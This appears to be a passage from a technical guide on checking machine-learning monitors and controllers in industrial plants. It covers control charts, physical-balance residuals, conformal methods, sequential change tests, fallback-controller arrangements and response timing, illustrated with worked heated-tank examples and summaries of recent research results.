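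| Sensor replacement | Usually conditional | Only if the new signal looks different | Run the old and new sensors side by side and compare the monitor's outputs | Measured for medical scanners; inferred for plants |
| New fault | New class for a classifier; conditional for a remaining-life predictor | Yes, if its features differ from those of known faults | Leave each known fault out of training in turn | Measured on bearing rigs and simulated engines |
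| New load range | Covariate, sometimes with a conditional part | Yes, and more so further from the training range | Train without the highest loads, then test on them | Coverage loss measured in five other extrapolation tests; inferred for vibration monitors |
| Ageing of the machine | Conditional | Not while the readings stay familiar | Train on early life and compare late-life estimates with direct measurements | Inferred |
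| Changed feedstock | Covariate if an input measures the change; otherwise conditional | Yes in the first case, no in the second | Leave out all production runs with one feedstock and compare the estimates with laboratory samples | Inferred |

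## Adding checks that do not rely on the model's own uncertainty

An ensemble's uncertainty can stay low when a sensor drifts, a machine ages or an unmeasured property of the feedstock changes. Engineers can add checks that use other information, such as the limits of past operation, the conservation of energy, laboratory results or the order in which readings arrive. None of these checks catches every fault, and two built from the same recordings often miss the same ones.

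### Range and operating-envelope limits

The simplest check stores the lowest and highest training value of each input and flags any reading outside that range. It would have caught the heated tank's move to 95 °C, which an ensemble could miss, and operators can see exactly why the flag appeared. Adding a limit on how fast a reading may change also catches a broken wire or a jump that the process could not have produced.

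Limits set separately for each input miss unusual combinations. A pump at full speed and a flow near zero may both be within range, but together they suggest a closed valve. An operating envelope catches this by setting the permitted flow at each speed. With dozens of inputs, however, there is never enough data to map every combination. Neither kind of limit detects a conditional shift when the readings look familiar, as with the street carbon monoxide sensor.

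Tightening the limits causes more false alarms. If a monitor has ten independent inputs, and normal readings exceed each input's limit 1% of the time, at least one input will be over its limit 9.6% of the time.

### Control charts: T-squared and squared prediction error

Process engineers usually check combinations of readings with principal component analysis (PCA). The software scales the sensor data from normal operation and finds the few directions in which the readings vary most. For a new set of readings x, it computes a score t_h along each retained direction h, then rebuilds the readings from those scores alone. Two charts follow:

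T² = Σ t_h² / λ_h

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here λ_h is the variance of score h in normal operation, and x̂ is the vector of reconstructed readings. T-squared rises when the readings change in a familiar pattern but by an unusually large amount, and the squared prediction error (SPE) rises when they break the pattern.

Suppose two thermometers in one tank normally rise and fall together with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and differ by only about 0.2 °C. PCA keeps one direction, in which both readings change equally. The limit for T² is about 6.6 with a 1% false-alarm rate, and SPE averages 0.02.

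| Change | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| Both thermometers rise by 6 °C | 9 | 0 |
| Only one rises by 6 °C | 2.25 | 18 |

Plants run both charts because T² detects the hot tank but misses the faulty thermometer, while SPE does the opposite. Both miss a small change that keeps the usual pattern, such as two thermometers of the same make drifting together by 2 °C.

Ordinary PCA captures only straight-line relations. Kernel PCA handles curved ones, but its charts are sensitive to the kernel's length scale, which someone has to choose. In *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation*, Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2026) treat the kernel parameters as uncertain. They draw many plausible values by Markov chain Monte Carlo, compute both charts for each draw, and average the results. They tested the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard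 simulation of a chemical plant, with 21 preset faults.

With a single length scale for all variables, averaging cut false alarms from 22% to 1% on the T² chart and from 19% to almost none on the SPE chart. Most of this reduction came from three of the 21 runs, in which the fixed kernel had led to alarms on at least 95% of normal samples, so averaging mainly helped when the kernel was badly chosen. It also lowered the share of faulty samples that T² detected from 57% to 46%.

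Averaging changed almost nothing when each variable had its own length scale. Seven of ten simple rules for choosing one length scale from healthy data did at least as well overall as the Bayesian charts, without any sampling. An engineer should probably try one of those rules first. The averaged charts caught no more than 1% of the samples with fault 3 or fault 9, whichever kernel Duma and colleagues used. Running two charts had a clearer benefit. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water changed suddenly, T² caught 15% of faulty samples and SPE caught 88%.

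### Distance in feature space

A similar check works on the features that a network computes before its last layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector f lies from the centre μ of a known condition, relative to the usual spread in that direction:

d(f) = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features for that condition. T² is the square of the same distance, computed on PCA scores instead of network features. The software measures the distance to the condition the classifier chose, or to the nearest condition, and flags the input if the distance is too large.

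A single centre per condition fails in a plant with several operating modes. Suppose a feature tracks throughput, and the plant runs at either 100 or 200 tonnes an hour. The overall centre is 150, so a fault that pushes throughput to 150 has a distance of zero. With a separate centre for each mode and a spread of 5 tonnes an hour, the same fault is 10 spreads from either centre.

In *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, Li, Atoui and Li (2025) apply this idea to unknown faults. They split the features of each known condition into as many clusters as there are modes and compute the Mahalanobis distance to each centre. They then fit a Weibull distribution, which suits extreme values, to the largest distances in each cluster. A new sample is treated as an unknown fault if its distance would be extreme even among these largest distances.

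On the Tennessee Eastman process, the method accepted 1.28% of unknown-fault samples as known, while six other scores, including softmax confidence, each accepted more than half on average. It wrongly rejected 1.12% of known samples, slightly fewer than the others. On a real test rig with two blockage faults, it was barely more accurate than the best competing method, at 99.7% against 99.5%.

These results apply only to a plant that stays in its known modes, because every test mode also appeared in training. A new product grade would form a new cluster, which the method would probably report as a fault. The known samples in the test set also appear to come from the same simulated runs as the training samples, which makes them easier for the method to accept as known.

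Li and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pulls the features of each cluster closer together. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that a similar term hurt detection on photographs, lowering the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937, even though it improved classification. Both versions beat a deep ensemble, which scored 0.883, but the comparison favours the distance method because its final stage trained on some real foreign images from one of the three test collections. Measuring distance in feature space also doesn't help against feature collapse.

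### Residuals against physical balances

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the value that a physical relation implies. If liquid enters a pipe junction at 10.0 kg/s and the two outlet meters total 9.4 kg/s, the residual is 0.6 kg/s. Either the junction leaks or a meter is wrong. The relation holds at any load, so a new operating condition does not by itself cause a flag, provided the balance includes every relevant term. A fault that does not affect the balance, such as a worn bearing, does not change the residual.

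*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* combines such residuals with an ensemble. The engineer first lists which variables appear in each physical equation of the plant, without needing exact parameter values. Software then finds small groups of equations that each have one more equation than unknowns, which gives both a measured and a calculated value for the same quantity. A fault affects only the groups that contain the faulty component, so the pattern of alarms narrows down its location.

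Recurrent neural networks, arranged in the order that the equations dictate, learn to calculate each value from fault-free data. For every new sample the ensemble outputs an estimate, a total standard deviation σ and an epistemic variance. The monitor then applies these rules:

1. If the epistemic variance is higher than in about 99% of the training data, reject the sample as unfamiliar.
2. Otherwise, raise an alarm if the residual exceeds 2.576σ, which corresponds to a 1% false-alarm rate.
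3. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.

An earlier version of the framework used a one-class support vector machine (SVM) for the first rule. This classifier draws a boundary around the training inputs and rejects any input outside it. The 2025 paper replaced it with the ensemble's disagreement and compared the two on a pair of simulated water tanks, the urea-dosing system of a truck, and the air path of a petrol engine. The truck data came from a workshop where technicians had fitted partly blocked components, and the engine data came from a test bench.

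| System | Rejection rule | Residual alarms for a fault it should ignore | Residual misses a fault it should detect | No residual raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | None | 9.1% | 23.0% | 15.1% |
| Water tanks | Ensemble | 2.2% | 43.8% | 16.8% |
| Water tanks | One-class SVM | 1.8% | 45.0% | 17.7% |
| Truck | None | 4.7% | 64.0% | 47.9% |
| Truck | Ensemble | 4.0% | 72.9% | 50.9% |
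| Truck | One-class SVM | 3.2% | 66.2% | 49.7% |
| Engine | None | 0.7% | 58.0% | 35.9% |
| Engine | Ensemble | 0.4% | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| Engine | One-class SVM | 0.7% | 64.3% | 41.7% |

Rejection made the alarms more specific, but many residuals then missed faults they were meant to detect. Detection across the whole plant fell less, because another residual often still raised an alarm. On healthy data, rejection hardly changed the false-alarm rate, whereas letting the threshold vary with σ cut it from 4.3% to 1.2% on the tanks and from 15.0% to 3.8% on the truck.

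The paper's main evidence that diagnosis improved overall is a combined error score, which multiplies the rate of wrongly excluded faults by the probability of an alarm. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore get a perfect score of zero, so a plant should look at missed faults separately.

The two rejection rules fail in different ways. A large change in an input that had little influence during training may not make the ensemble's predictions diverge, but the SVM will still detect it. The SVM becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows, because data in many dimensions is sparse. The SVM had the better combined score on the tanks and the truck, and the ensemble had the better combined score on the engine.

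Using a network to calculate the physical relation also weakens the check. One residual on the water tanks kept giving false alarms for a blockage that should not have affected it, because its network had learned a correlation between signals instead of the real dynamics. The paper suggests adding recordings of faults elsewhere in the plant to the training data, since the unaffected part still works normally in those recordings. It is safer to have an engineer write the balance by hand where possible.

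### A slowly drifting temperature sensor

Suppose the heated tank receives 2 kg of water-like liquid a second at 20 °C and heats it to 80 °C. This takes 2 × 4.2 × 60 = 504 kW, not counting a constant heat loss through the walls. The thermometer then starts to read too high, and its error grows by 0.05 °C each day. The controller keeps the reading at 80 °C by reducing the steam, so the liquid's actual temperature gradually falls below 80 °C.

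The energy-balance residual is the heat the steam supplies minus the heat the liquid should carry away at the displayed temperature. Each degree of drift changes the residual by 8.4 kW. The engineer has set the alarm at 15 kW, three times the standard deviation of the hourly average.

| Day | Displayed temperature | True temperature | Heat from steam | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 °C | 80 °C | 504 kW | 0 |
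| 20 | 80 °C | 79 °C | 496 kW | −8 kW |
| 36 | 80 °C | 78.2 °C | 489 kW | −15 kW |
| 60 | 80 °C | 77 °C | 479 kW | −25 kW |

A virtual sensor that estimates product concentration from the tank temperature, feed temperature and feed flow receives the same inputs on day 60 as on day 0, so its ensemble variance is the same. The envelope limit on temperature isn't triggered either, because the displayed temperature stays at 80 °C. If the drifting thermometer fed only the monitor and not the controller, its reading would rise, but it would take 100 days to reach a limit of 85 °C. The energy balance raises an alarm on day 36 in either case.

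The residual can't identify the faulty instrument. A steam meter that reads 3% low would produce the same residual, so a technician has to compare the thermometer with a reference. Wet insulation could also hide thermometer drift. If it increased heat loss by 10 kW, the controller would add steam, which would cancel the effect of 1.2 °C of drift.

Adding steam flow to the ensemble's inputs would give it evidence of the problem, but the flow is only 5% lower on day 60, which may be well within its normal range. A squared prediction error (SPE) chart that included steam flow would be more likely to detect the problem, because the usual relation between steam, flow and temperature no longer holds.

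Benchmarks tend to use much faster drift. The stirred-tank simulation used by Li and colleagues includes a temperature error that grows by 0.05 degrees per unit of time. If that unit is the one-minute sampling interval, the error would reach in 36 minutes the drift that takes 36 days in this example. The simulated drift was also one of the known faults, with examples in the training data.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

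Laboratory results offer a check that doesn't depend on the thermometer at all. Adaptive conformal inference, which El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, credit to Gibbs and Candès (2021), uses them to adjust the width of a virtual sensor's intervals. It replaces the fixed miss rate α of split conformal prediction with a working level α_t and updates that level after each result:

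α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The error err_t is 1 if the interval missed the laboratory value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which usually widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out only when there are nine hits for every miss, which is the target rate.

This requires no assumption that the plant stays the same. If α_t falls below zero, the method returns an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss, so α_t cannot fall much further. If α_t starts at 0.1, the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 10.9, however long the sensor runs. That allows at most 20 misses in 100 laboratory samples, where the target is 10, and at most 110 in 1,000 samples, where the target is 100.

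The guarantee weakens when results arrive late. If each result arrives eight estimates after the one it checks, the updates split into eight separate sequences, each with its own allowance, and the limit rises to about 87 extra misses. El Halabi and Brandt add that a delay's effect depends mostly on its length relative to how long the errors stay similar. The ratio of these two durations explained performance well in simulations where each error partly carried over into the next, but less well when the variability of the errors changed instead.

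A steadily falling α_t indicates that the sensor is getting worse, including under a conditional shift. But the method only widens the interval and does not correct a biased estimate. Unlike the weighted method that abstained on unfamiliar inputs, it cannot react until the first true values arrive.

### Sequential tests for a change in the data stream

A conformal martingale looks for a lasting change by accumulating weak evidence from many readings. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it as a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed:

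1. Give each new reading a score, such as the virtual sensor's error or the classifier's entropy.
2. Compute its p-value, the share of scores, including its own, that are at least as large. If it is the fifth largest of 100, the p-value is 0.05.
3. Multiply the accumulated stake, which starts at 1, by a factor that rewards small p-values, such as 1.5 − p.
4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches a limit, such as 20.

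If nothing has changed, every p-value is equally likely and the factor averages 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the test runs, whereas an ordinary threshold will eventually give a false alarm. If the scores rise and the p-value stays at 0.05, the stake grows by 45% with each reading and passes 20 on the ninth.

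When the score is a prediction error, the test can detect a conditional shift (a change in the relation between input and answer), because the errors change even if the inputs do not. Prinster and colleagues run a second test on the inputs alone. An alarm from only the first test suggests a conditional shift. This distinction cannot be drawn from the monitor's own uncertainty, but the first test requires true values to calculate the errors.

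Detection may be slow when a change follows a long period of normal readings. If the software ranks each reading against all earlier ones, readings from after the change gradually enter the comparison and begin to look normal. A fixed reference set avoids this, but unsuccessful bets can still use up the stake before any change occurs. In simulations reported in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026), the median delay of an existing fixed-reference test grew from 24 readings for an immediate change to 216 for a change after 4,000 normal readings.

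Their remedy keeps part of the initial stake in reserve and uses it to start a new round of betting at every reading. In the same setting, it detected 90% of changes within 72 readings, compared with 245 for the older test. They also prove that any test that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm must slow down somewhat as the quiet period gets longer, but that the delay need grow only with the logarithm of that period.

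The false-alarm guarantee needs exchangeable scores, and plant data rarely provides them, since a tank that is warm now will probably be warm a minute later. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a conformal martingale to control an adaptive filter that corrected forecasts. They tested it on five real data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic. The martingale raised alarms in all 135 runs on uncontaminated data, but in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable scores. Each alarm triggered an automatic adjustment of the filter, and at one point in the weather data these adjustments made the error 12 times as large as it would have been without them. The software package in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) leaves the response to an alarm as a separate decision, which seems wise in a plant.

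Using a single summary value per run can reduce the dependence. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot. A plant could use one value per batch, though nine batches may take more than a week. Wear and sensor drift between runs still weaken the guarantee.

Some changes also leave the p-values looking normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) reports that tests for generally higher or lower scores have almost no power against a symmetric change, such as an instrument's noise growing equally in both directions. A test for greater spread detected it. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even a drastic change can leave the p-values uniform, so no conformal martingale will detect it, whatever its betting rule.

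### Why two detectors can miss the same fault

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. If the misses have correlation ρ, and each detector misses a share p, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

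This correlation arises because an ensemble and a one-class SVM trained on the same recordings have the same gaps. If a valve was already sticking when the plant made those recordings, both learn to treat sticking as normal. They also read the same sensors, often after the same filtering. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* acknowledges that even its ensemble members are not strictly independent, because they share a training set.

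Suppose 8% of faults look so much like normal operation that any detector trained on these recordings misses them, and that each detector independently misses about 2.2% of the rest. Each detector then misses 10% of faults overall, and two together miss 8.0%. Adding a third of the same kind would still leave 8.0%. Pairing the first detector instead with an energy balance that misses half of all faults, independently of that detector, would reduce the joint misses to 5%. The energy balance is a much weaker detector, but it is the better addition because it fails on different faults.

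Every added detector also brings false flags. If two independent detectors each wrongly flag 2% of normal readings, together they flag almost 4%. Requiring both to agree would nearly eliminate false flags, but the system would then miss any fault that either detector missed.

Engineers can estimate the dependence between two detectors by withholding known faults from training and counting how many both miss. If each detector misses 10% of 40 withheld faults, and the misses are independent, the expected number of joint misses is 0.4. Three or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a shared blind spot. Finding no joint misses would prove little, and both detectors could still miss faults that nobody has recorded. The most useful second check therefore draws on a different source, such as a laboratory sample, a physical balance or the plant's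 written records. For example, Zong and colleagues' method for correcting virtual sensors reads shift logs and maintenance records, where a technician may have noted replacing a thermometer, a change that no sensor reading would reveal.

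## Acting on the warning inside a control loop

A technician can review a flagged diagnosis later, but when a learned model's output moves a valve, the plant may already be responding to a wrong output by the time a flag appears. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how the control system will respond to a flag, based on how quickly the process can reach a dangerous state and whether a simpler controller could still return it to safe operation.

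### What feedback changes

A controller changes the data that it and its monitor later receive. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, trained networks to predict how a simulated robot would move after each command. The prediction errors were larger with the controller running than on recorded data, because successive readings in a running loop depend strongly on each other, so fixed thresholds gave frequent false positives. The researchers solved this by running the robot normally for 300 steps and setting the threshold at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the resulting errors. A plant should likewise set its threshold on data recorded while the learned controller is running.

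Feedback can also hide a fault. Suppose the heated tank's steam coil can deliver 1,000 kW, about twice the 504 kW the tank needs, but scale builds up on the coil and reduces its capacity by 10 kW a day. The controller opens the steam valve a little further each day, so the temperature stays at 80 °C for 49 days and starts to fall only on the 50th, when the valve is fully open. A monitor that reads only the temperature can't detect the fault until then. One that also reads the valve position could detect it much earlier, because the valve goes from half open to two-thirds open by day 25.

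Small errors accumulate when each action changes the starting point for the next. Suppose the tank's true outflow is 2 kg/s, and the controller matches the inflow to a virtual sensor's estimate of it. If the estimate is 1% too high, the tank gains 72 kg an hour, or 12% of its contents. A level gauge would reveal the build-up, but the virtual sensor's uncertainty might not change.

### Uncertainty about an action and the harm it could do

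A situation's familiarity is not a reliable measure of its safety. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings the movements became very unlike those in training but the pole stayed up, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity would have stopped a working system.

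Lin and colleagues therefore predict whether the system will cross a safety limit. Their monitor takes the last five states of a simulated car, predicts the next five and finds the smallest clearance from any obstacle. It subtracts a margin, which adaptive conformal prediction adjusts after each result, and raises an alarm if the remainder is below the required minimum. It also saves badly predicted stretches of driving and trains extra predictors on them. The table shows the results when the car lost five of its 21 distance readings.

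| Monitor | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning (steps, at most 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| With adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| With adaptive margin and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |

Most of the improvement came from retraining on data from the new condition, which a monitor would not have when that condition first occurred.

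Adaptive conformal prediction again guarantees only the long-run rate of misses. A miss here is a margin that proves too small. With the researchers' settings, misses can exceed the 10% target by up to 21, so a 200-step run, the longest in the car test, could have 41 misses instead of 20. One miss at the wrong moment is enough to cause a collision. The method also assumes that the car's position and the obstacles are known without error. In a plant, a drifting thermometer would break the equivalent assumption.

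Another approach is to measure uncertainty about the consequences of an action. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, does this for a learned controller that sets generators, batteries and transformer taps in a simulated power-distribution network. Several networks, each run repeatedly with dropout, predict the range of future rewards that a proposed action could lead to. Let Q_b(τ) be the reward at quantile τ in prediction b, and Q̄(τ) the average over all B predictions. The epistemic uncertainty is

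(1/B) Σ ∫ [Q_b(τ) − Q̄(τ)]² dτ

with the integral running from 0 to 1. It is zero when all the predictions agree, even if each one covers a wide range of rewards. The width of the individual predictions measures the aleatoric part.

Zhang compared this measure with four conventional ones based on distance or density in the controller's feature space. All five were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar conditions, with AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.986 for Zhang's measure, depending on ensemble size, and 0.967 to 0.977 for the others. But only Zhang's measure gave much indication of which unfamiliar days the controller would handle badly. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, compared with −0.22 to −0.16 for the other four. For violations of voltage and line limits, the correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.11 or less for the others. An AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore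 not enough to choose a trigger for a control loop.

### Choosing a response

The table lists the main responses, roughly from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Response | What the control system does | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Sends a message and leaves control unchanged | The learned controller can do little harm before someone acts |
| Hold last value | Keeps the valve at its last accepted position | The process is slow and its load is steady |
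| Restrict the action | Lets the learned controller continue within narrower limits | The plant can recover from any command within those limits |
| Switch to the fallback controller | Gives control to a simpler, trusted controller | The fallback can still recover the plant and has working sensors |
| Trip | Stops the process through the protection system | The stopped state is safe, and the plant can reach it safely |

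Engineers should choose carefully whether to hold the sensor reading or the valve position. Most industrial controllers keep adjusting the valve while the reading differs from the set point. If the software freezes a virtual sensor's reading at 79 °C and the set point is 80 °C, the controller will keep opening the steam valve until the hold ends. Freezing the valve avoids this but leaves the tank temperature uncontrolled. If the feed then becomes 5 °C colder, the tank cools by about 0.9 °C in the first minute and 4.3 °C in ten minutes.

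The best response also depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues used one signal for unusual sensor readings and another for errors in predicting the robot's next movement. Their system repaired the sensor data in response to unusual readings and reduced the command by 30% in response to prediction errors, which suggest a change in load or friction. When both disturbances were present, the robot completed 80.4% of its tasks, compared with 44.6% without any response. A rule that applied both responses whenever either signal crossed its threshold achieved 59.4%. This combined rule did worse than no response under every change in the robot's dynamics that the researchers tested.

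The sensor repair was unrealistically good because it averaged five fresh readings that the simulator generated from the robot's true state. A plant would need a filter, and averaging cannot remove a steady drift. Reducing commands by 30% usually makes a robot move less, but it could be dangerous in a plant, where a reactor that receives 30% less coolant may overheat. It is usually better to limit how far a valve can move from its last accepted position.

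### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex arrangement, which dates from the 1990s, combines a learned controller, a trusted controller and a switch. The learned controller normally runs the plant because it performs better. Before each command takes effect, the switch checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the plant safe after it. If not, the trusted controller takes over. Safety then depends on the trusted controller and the switch, which are simple enough to analyse, so no mistake by the learned controller can cause an accident as long as those two work correctly.

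An uncertainty detector can trigger an earlier switch, but it can't replace this check. Without the check, a network that is confidently wrong would keep control until the trusted controller could no longer recover the plant.

It is difficult to work out which states a system can recover from. One method calculates, for each state, the smallest safety margin that would occur from then on under the best possible controller. If this value is zero or less, failure is unavoidable. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) train a network to estimate the value, along with a safe policy to act as the fallback.

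The network may overstate how safe a state is. To correct this, the researchers simulate the safe policy from a sample of states and measure how far the estimated value exceeds the margin the policy achieves. Split conformal prediction uses these errors to calculate a correction. In an invented example with a correction of 0.12, the normal controller keeps control when the estimated value is 0.30 but loses it when the value is 0.10.

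At a 90% confidence level, the corrected value is a valid lower limit at least 90% of the time, provided that the calibration states and the new ones are exchangeable. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can break this assumption, because it changes when the system switches and therefore which states it visits. They add a second calibration by running the finished system from new starting states and measuring the smallest safety margin in each run. This guarantee covers further runs with the same distribution of starting states, but not a plant that has since changed. The fallback is also a learned policy with no guarantee, so the overall assurance is weaker than in a Simplex arrangement with a fully analysed controller.

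In Zhang's system, the fallback is an optimiser that finds the cheapest settings for the current hour that satisfy a simplified model of the network's voltage and line limits. To set the threshold, Zhang collected simulated states in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference policy. With a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the uncertainty that 90% of these bad states exceed.

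At this threshold, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from violated limits. With a tolerated miss rate of 20%, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. Choosing the same number of episodes at random would have removed at most about 76% and 62%, so the uncertainty helped select the right ones. But a plant that needs the optimiser as a fallback in most episodes gains little from the learned controller.

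The 10% miss rate applies only to the calibration states, which came from artificial changes in demand, solar output and prices. The rate could be much higher for other kinds of change. Zhang also found that uncertainty rose when an attacker falsified sensor readings, but switching to an optimiser that reads the same sensors may not help, because it would act on the same false values. A fallback is more useful if it has at least one independent measurement.

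### Barrier functions and safety certificates

A control barrier function restricts the controller more tightly as the plant approaches a limit. Suppose the tank must stay below 90 °C. With a temperature T, the rule is

rate of temperature rise ≤ α(90 − T)

where the engineer chooses α. With α = 0.01 per second, the tank may warm by up to 0.1 °C per second at 80 °C, but by only 0.01 °C per second at 89 °C. This is safe but slow, because the steam coil could heat the tank by about 0.2 °C per second. With α = 0.1, the rule doesn't restrict the coil until 88 °C, which may be too late for a slow valve.

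Kim, Kee and Panagou (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, adjust the settings of a control barrier function while a simulated robot moves. The controller updates every 50 milliseconds. An ensemble of three networks predicts the risk and progress for many candidate settings. The software rejects a candidate if the networks' predictions differ too much, or if the average risk across the worst 5% of predicted outcomes is too high. It then picks the remaining candidate with the fastest expected progress.

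The results below are from 100 trials of a wheeled robot among obstacles. A failure means that the robot collided or that no permitted command satisfied the safety rule.

| Setting | Failures | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, cautious | 0% | 31.1 s |
| Fixed, aggressive | 39% | 10.3 s |
| Adjusted by the ensemble | 0% | 10.8 s |

The adjusted setting was nearly as fast as the aggressive one and, unlike it, had no failures in 100 trials. That result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. In a harder test with moving obstacles, the method failed in 1% of trials.

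Kim and colleagues set the disagreement threshold so that at least 95% of familiar trajectories never exceed it. This limits how often the software wrongly rejects familiar situations, provided they are exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. It does not limit how many unfamiliar situations go undetected. A separate proof shows that the robot stays safe if every setting remains valid past the next update, but the networks can only estimate whether it will.

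A barrier certificate is a function used to show that a controller is safe. It assigns each state a non-negative number that is at least 1 outside the safe region and does not rise, on average, from one step to the next. If the number is 0.05 at the start, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most 5%. A certificate learned by a neural network may not meet the requirement that the number does not rise on average, especially after the plant changes.

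In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test this requirement during operation. They use the same kind of betting as the conformal martingales described earlier, with a stake that grows when the certificate's value keeps rising. If the certificate is valid, the chance of an alarm during a run is at most a chosen level, even if the data are not exchangeable. However, the method does not limit the chance of missing a danger.

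The researchers tried this on a robot arm with a pretrained controller and six types of fault, such as a rotated command or a constant push. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. Without this response, the arm left its safe workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With it, the arm left in 19. To get this result, the researchers lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard 10% limit, the arm left its safe workspace in 40 runs. There were no alarms in fault-free runs at the looser setting.

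This kind of alarm does not necessarily mean danger. In another simulated system, a disturbance made the certificate invalid and caused alarms in 47% of runs, but the system never left its safe region.

### A time budget

A correct warning doesn't help if the plant crosses its limit before the response takes effect. Suppose the learned controller wrongly opens the tank's steam valve all the way. The temperature starts at 80 °C and rises by at most 0.2 °C per second, so it takes at least 50 seconds to reach the 90 °C limit. The monitor scores a new window every 2 seconds and switches to the fallback controller after several flags in a row. The delays in the table are invented.

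| Stage | 5 flags in a row | 15 flags in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer lag | 5 s | 5 s |
| Wait for the next window | 2 s | 2 s |
| 50 dropout passes | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Wait for the remaining flags | 8 s | 28 s |
| Switch to the fallback controller | 1 s | 1 s |
| Steam valve closes | 10 s | 10 s |
| Coil releases its remaining heat | 6 s | 6 s |
| **Total** | **32.1 s** | **52.1 s** |
| **Highest temperature** | **86.4 °C** | **90.4 °C** |

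When the persistence rule requires five flags, the fallback controller stops the rise 18 seconds before the limit, but when it requires 15, the tank crosses the limit. The network passes add very little delay, so a faster uncertainty method would not help. The persistence rule causes the only large delay that an engineer can change without replacing equipment, and shortening that delay increases false alarms.

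The times in the table also depend on the uncertainty rising as soon as the valve opens. If it stays low until the tank reaches 84 °C, 20 seconds pass first, and even the five-flag rule takes 52.1 seconds in total. The same problem occurred with some of the robot arm's faults, which took the arm out of its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before Cao and colleagues' monitor had enough evidence for an alarm.

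An ordinary temperature switch would work here without a neural network. If it acts when the displayed temperature reaches 85 °C, the remaining delays add up to 22 seconds and the temperature peaks at no more than 89.4 °C. The uncertainty detector adds protection only if it acts earlier than this switch, or if no sensor measures the hazard directly.

### Repeated switching

A fallback controller often brings the plant back to familiar conditions, which lowers the uncertainty. If the learned controller then resumes automatically, it may drive the plant back to the state that caused the switch. The valve would keep moving back and forth, and the product might never settle.

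Switching can even make a plant unstable when both controllers are stable. Suppose x and y are two deviations from normal, such as in temperature and level. At each step, the controllers change them as follows:

- Controller A makes the new x equal to 2y and the new y equal to 0.
- Controller B makes the new x equal to 0 and the new y equal to 2x.

Either controller alone removes all deviations within two steps. But if x starts at 1 and y at 0, and the plant alternates between B and A, the deviation grows from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. Testing each controller separately would not reveal this, so engineers need to test the whole system, including the switching.

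A minimum time in each mode and a lower threshold for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it both reduce the risk from frequent switching. The fallback controller should also start from the current valve position so that the valve doesn't jump when it takes over. Tabbara and colleagues consider two rules for their ensemble of safe policies. One keeps the chosen policy until the normal controller is safe again, and the other picks the safest policy again at every step. The first switches less often, but the second can respond if the chosen policy turns out to be poor.

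The simplest rule is to return to the learned controller only after a person has found the cause of the warning. Every false alarm then keeps the plant on the less efficient controller until somebody investigates.

### Handing over to an operator

An operator is too slow to be the fallback for the tank. If the operator takes three minutes to notice the alarm, understand the situation and choose an action, the temperature will have passed its limit more than two minutes earlier. The fallback controller should therefore act first, and the operator can decide what to do once the plant is stable. In a slower process, such as a thickener, handing control directly to the operator may be reasonable.

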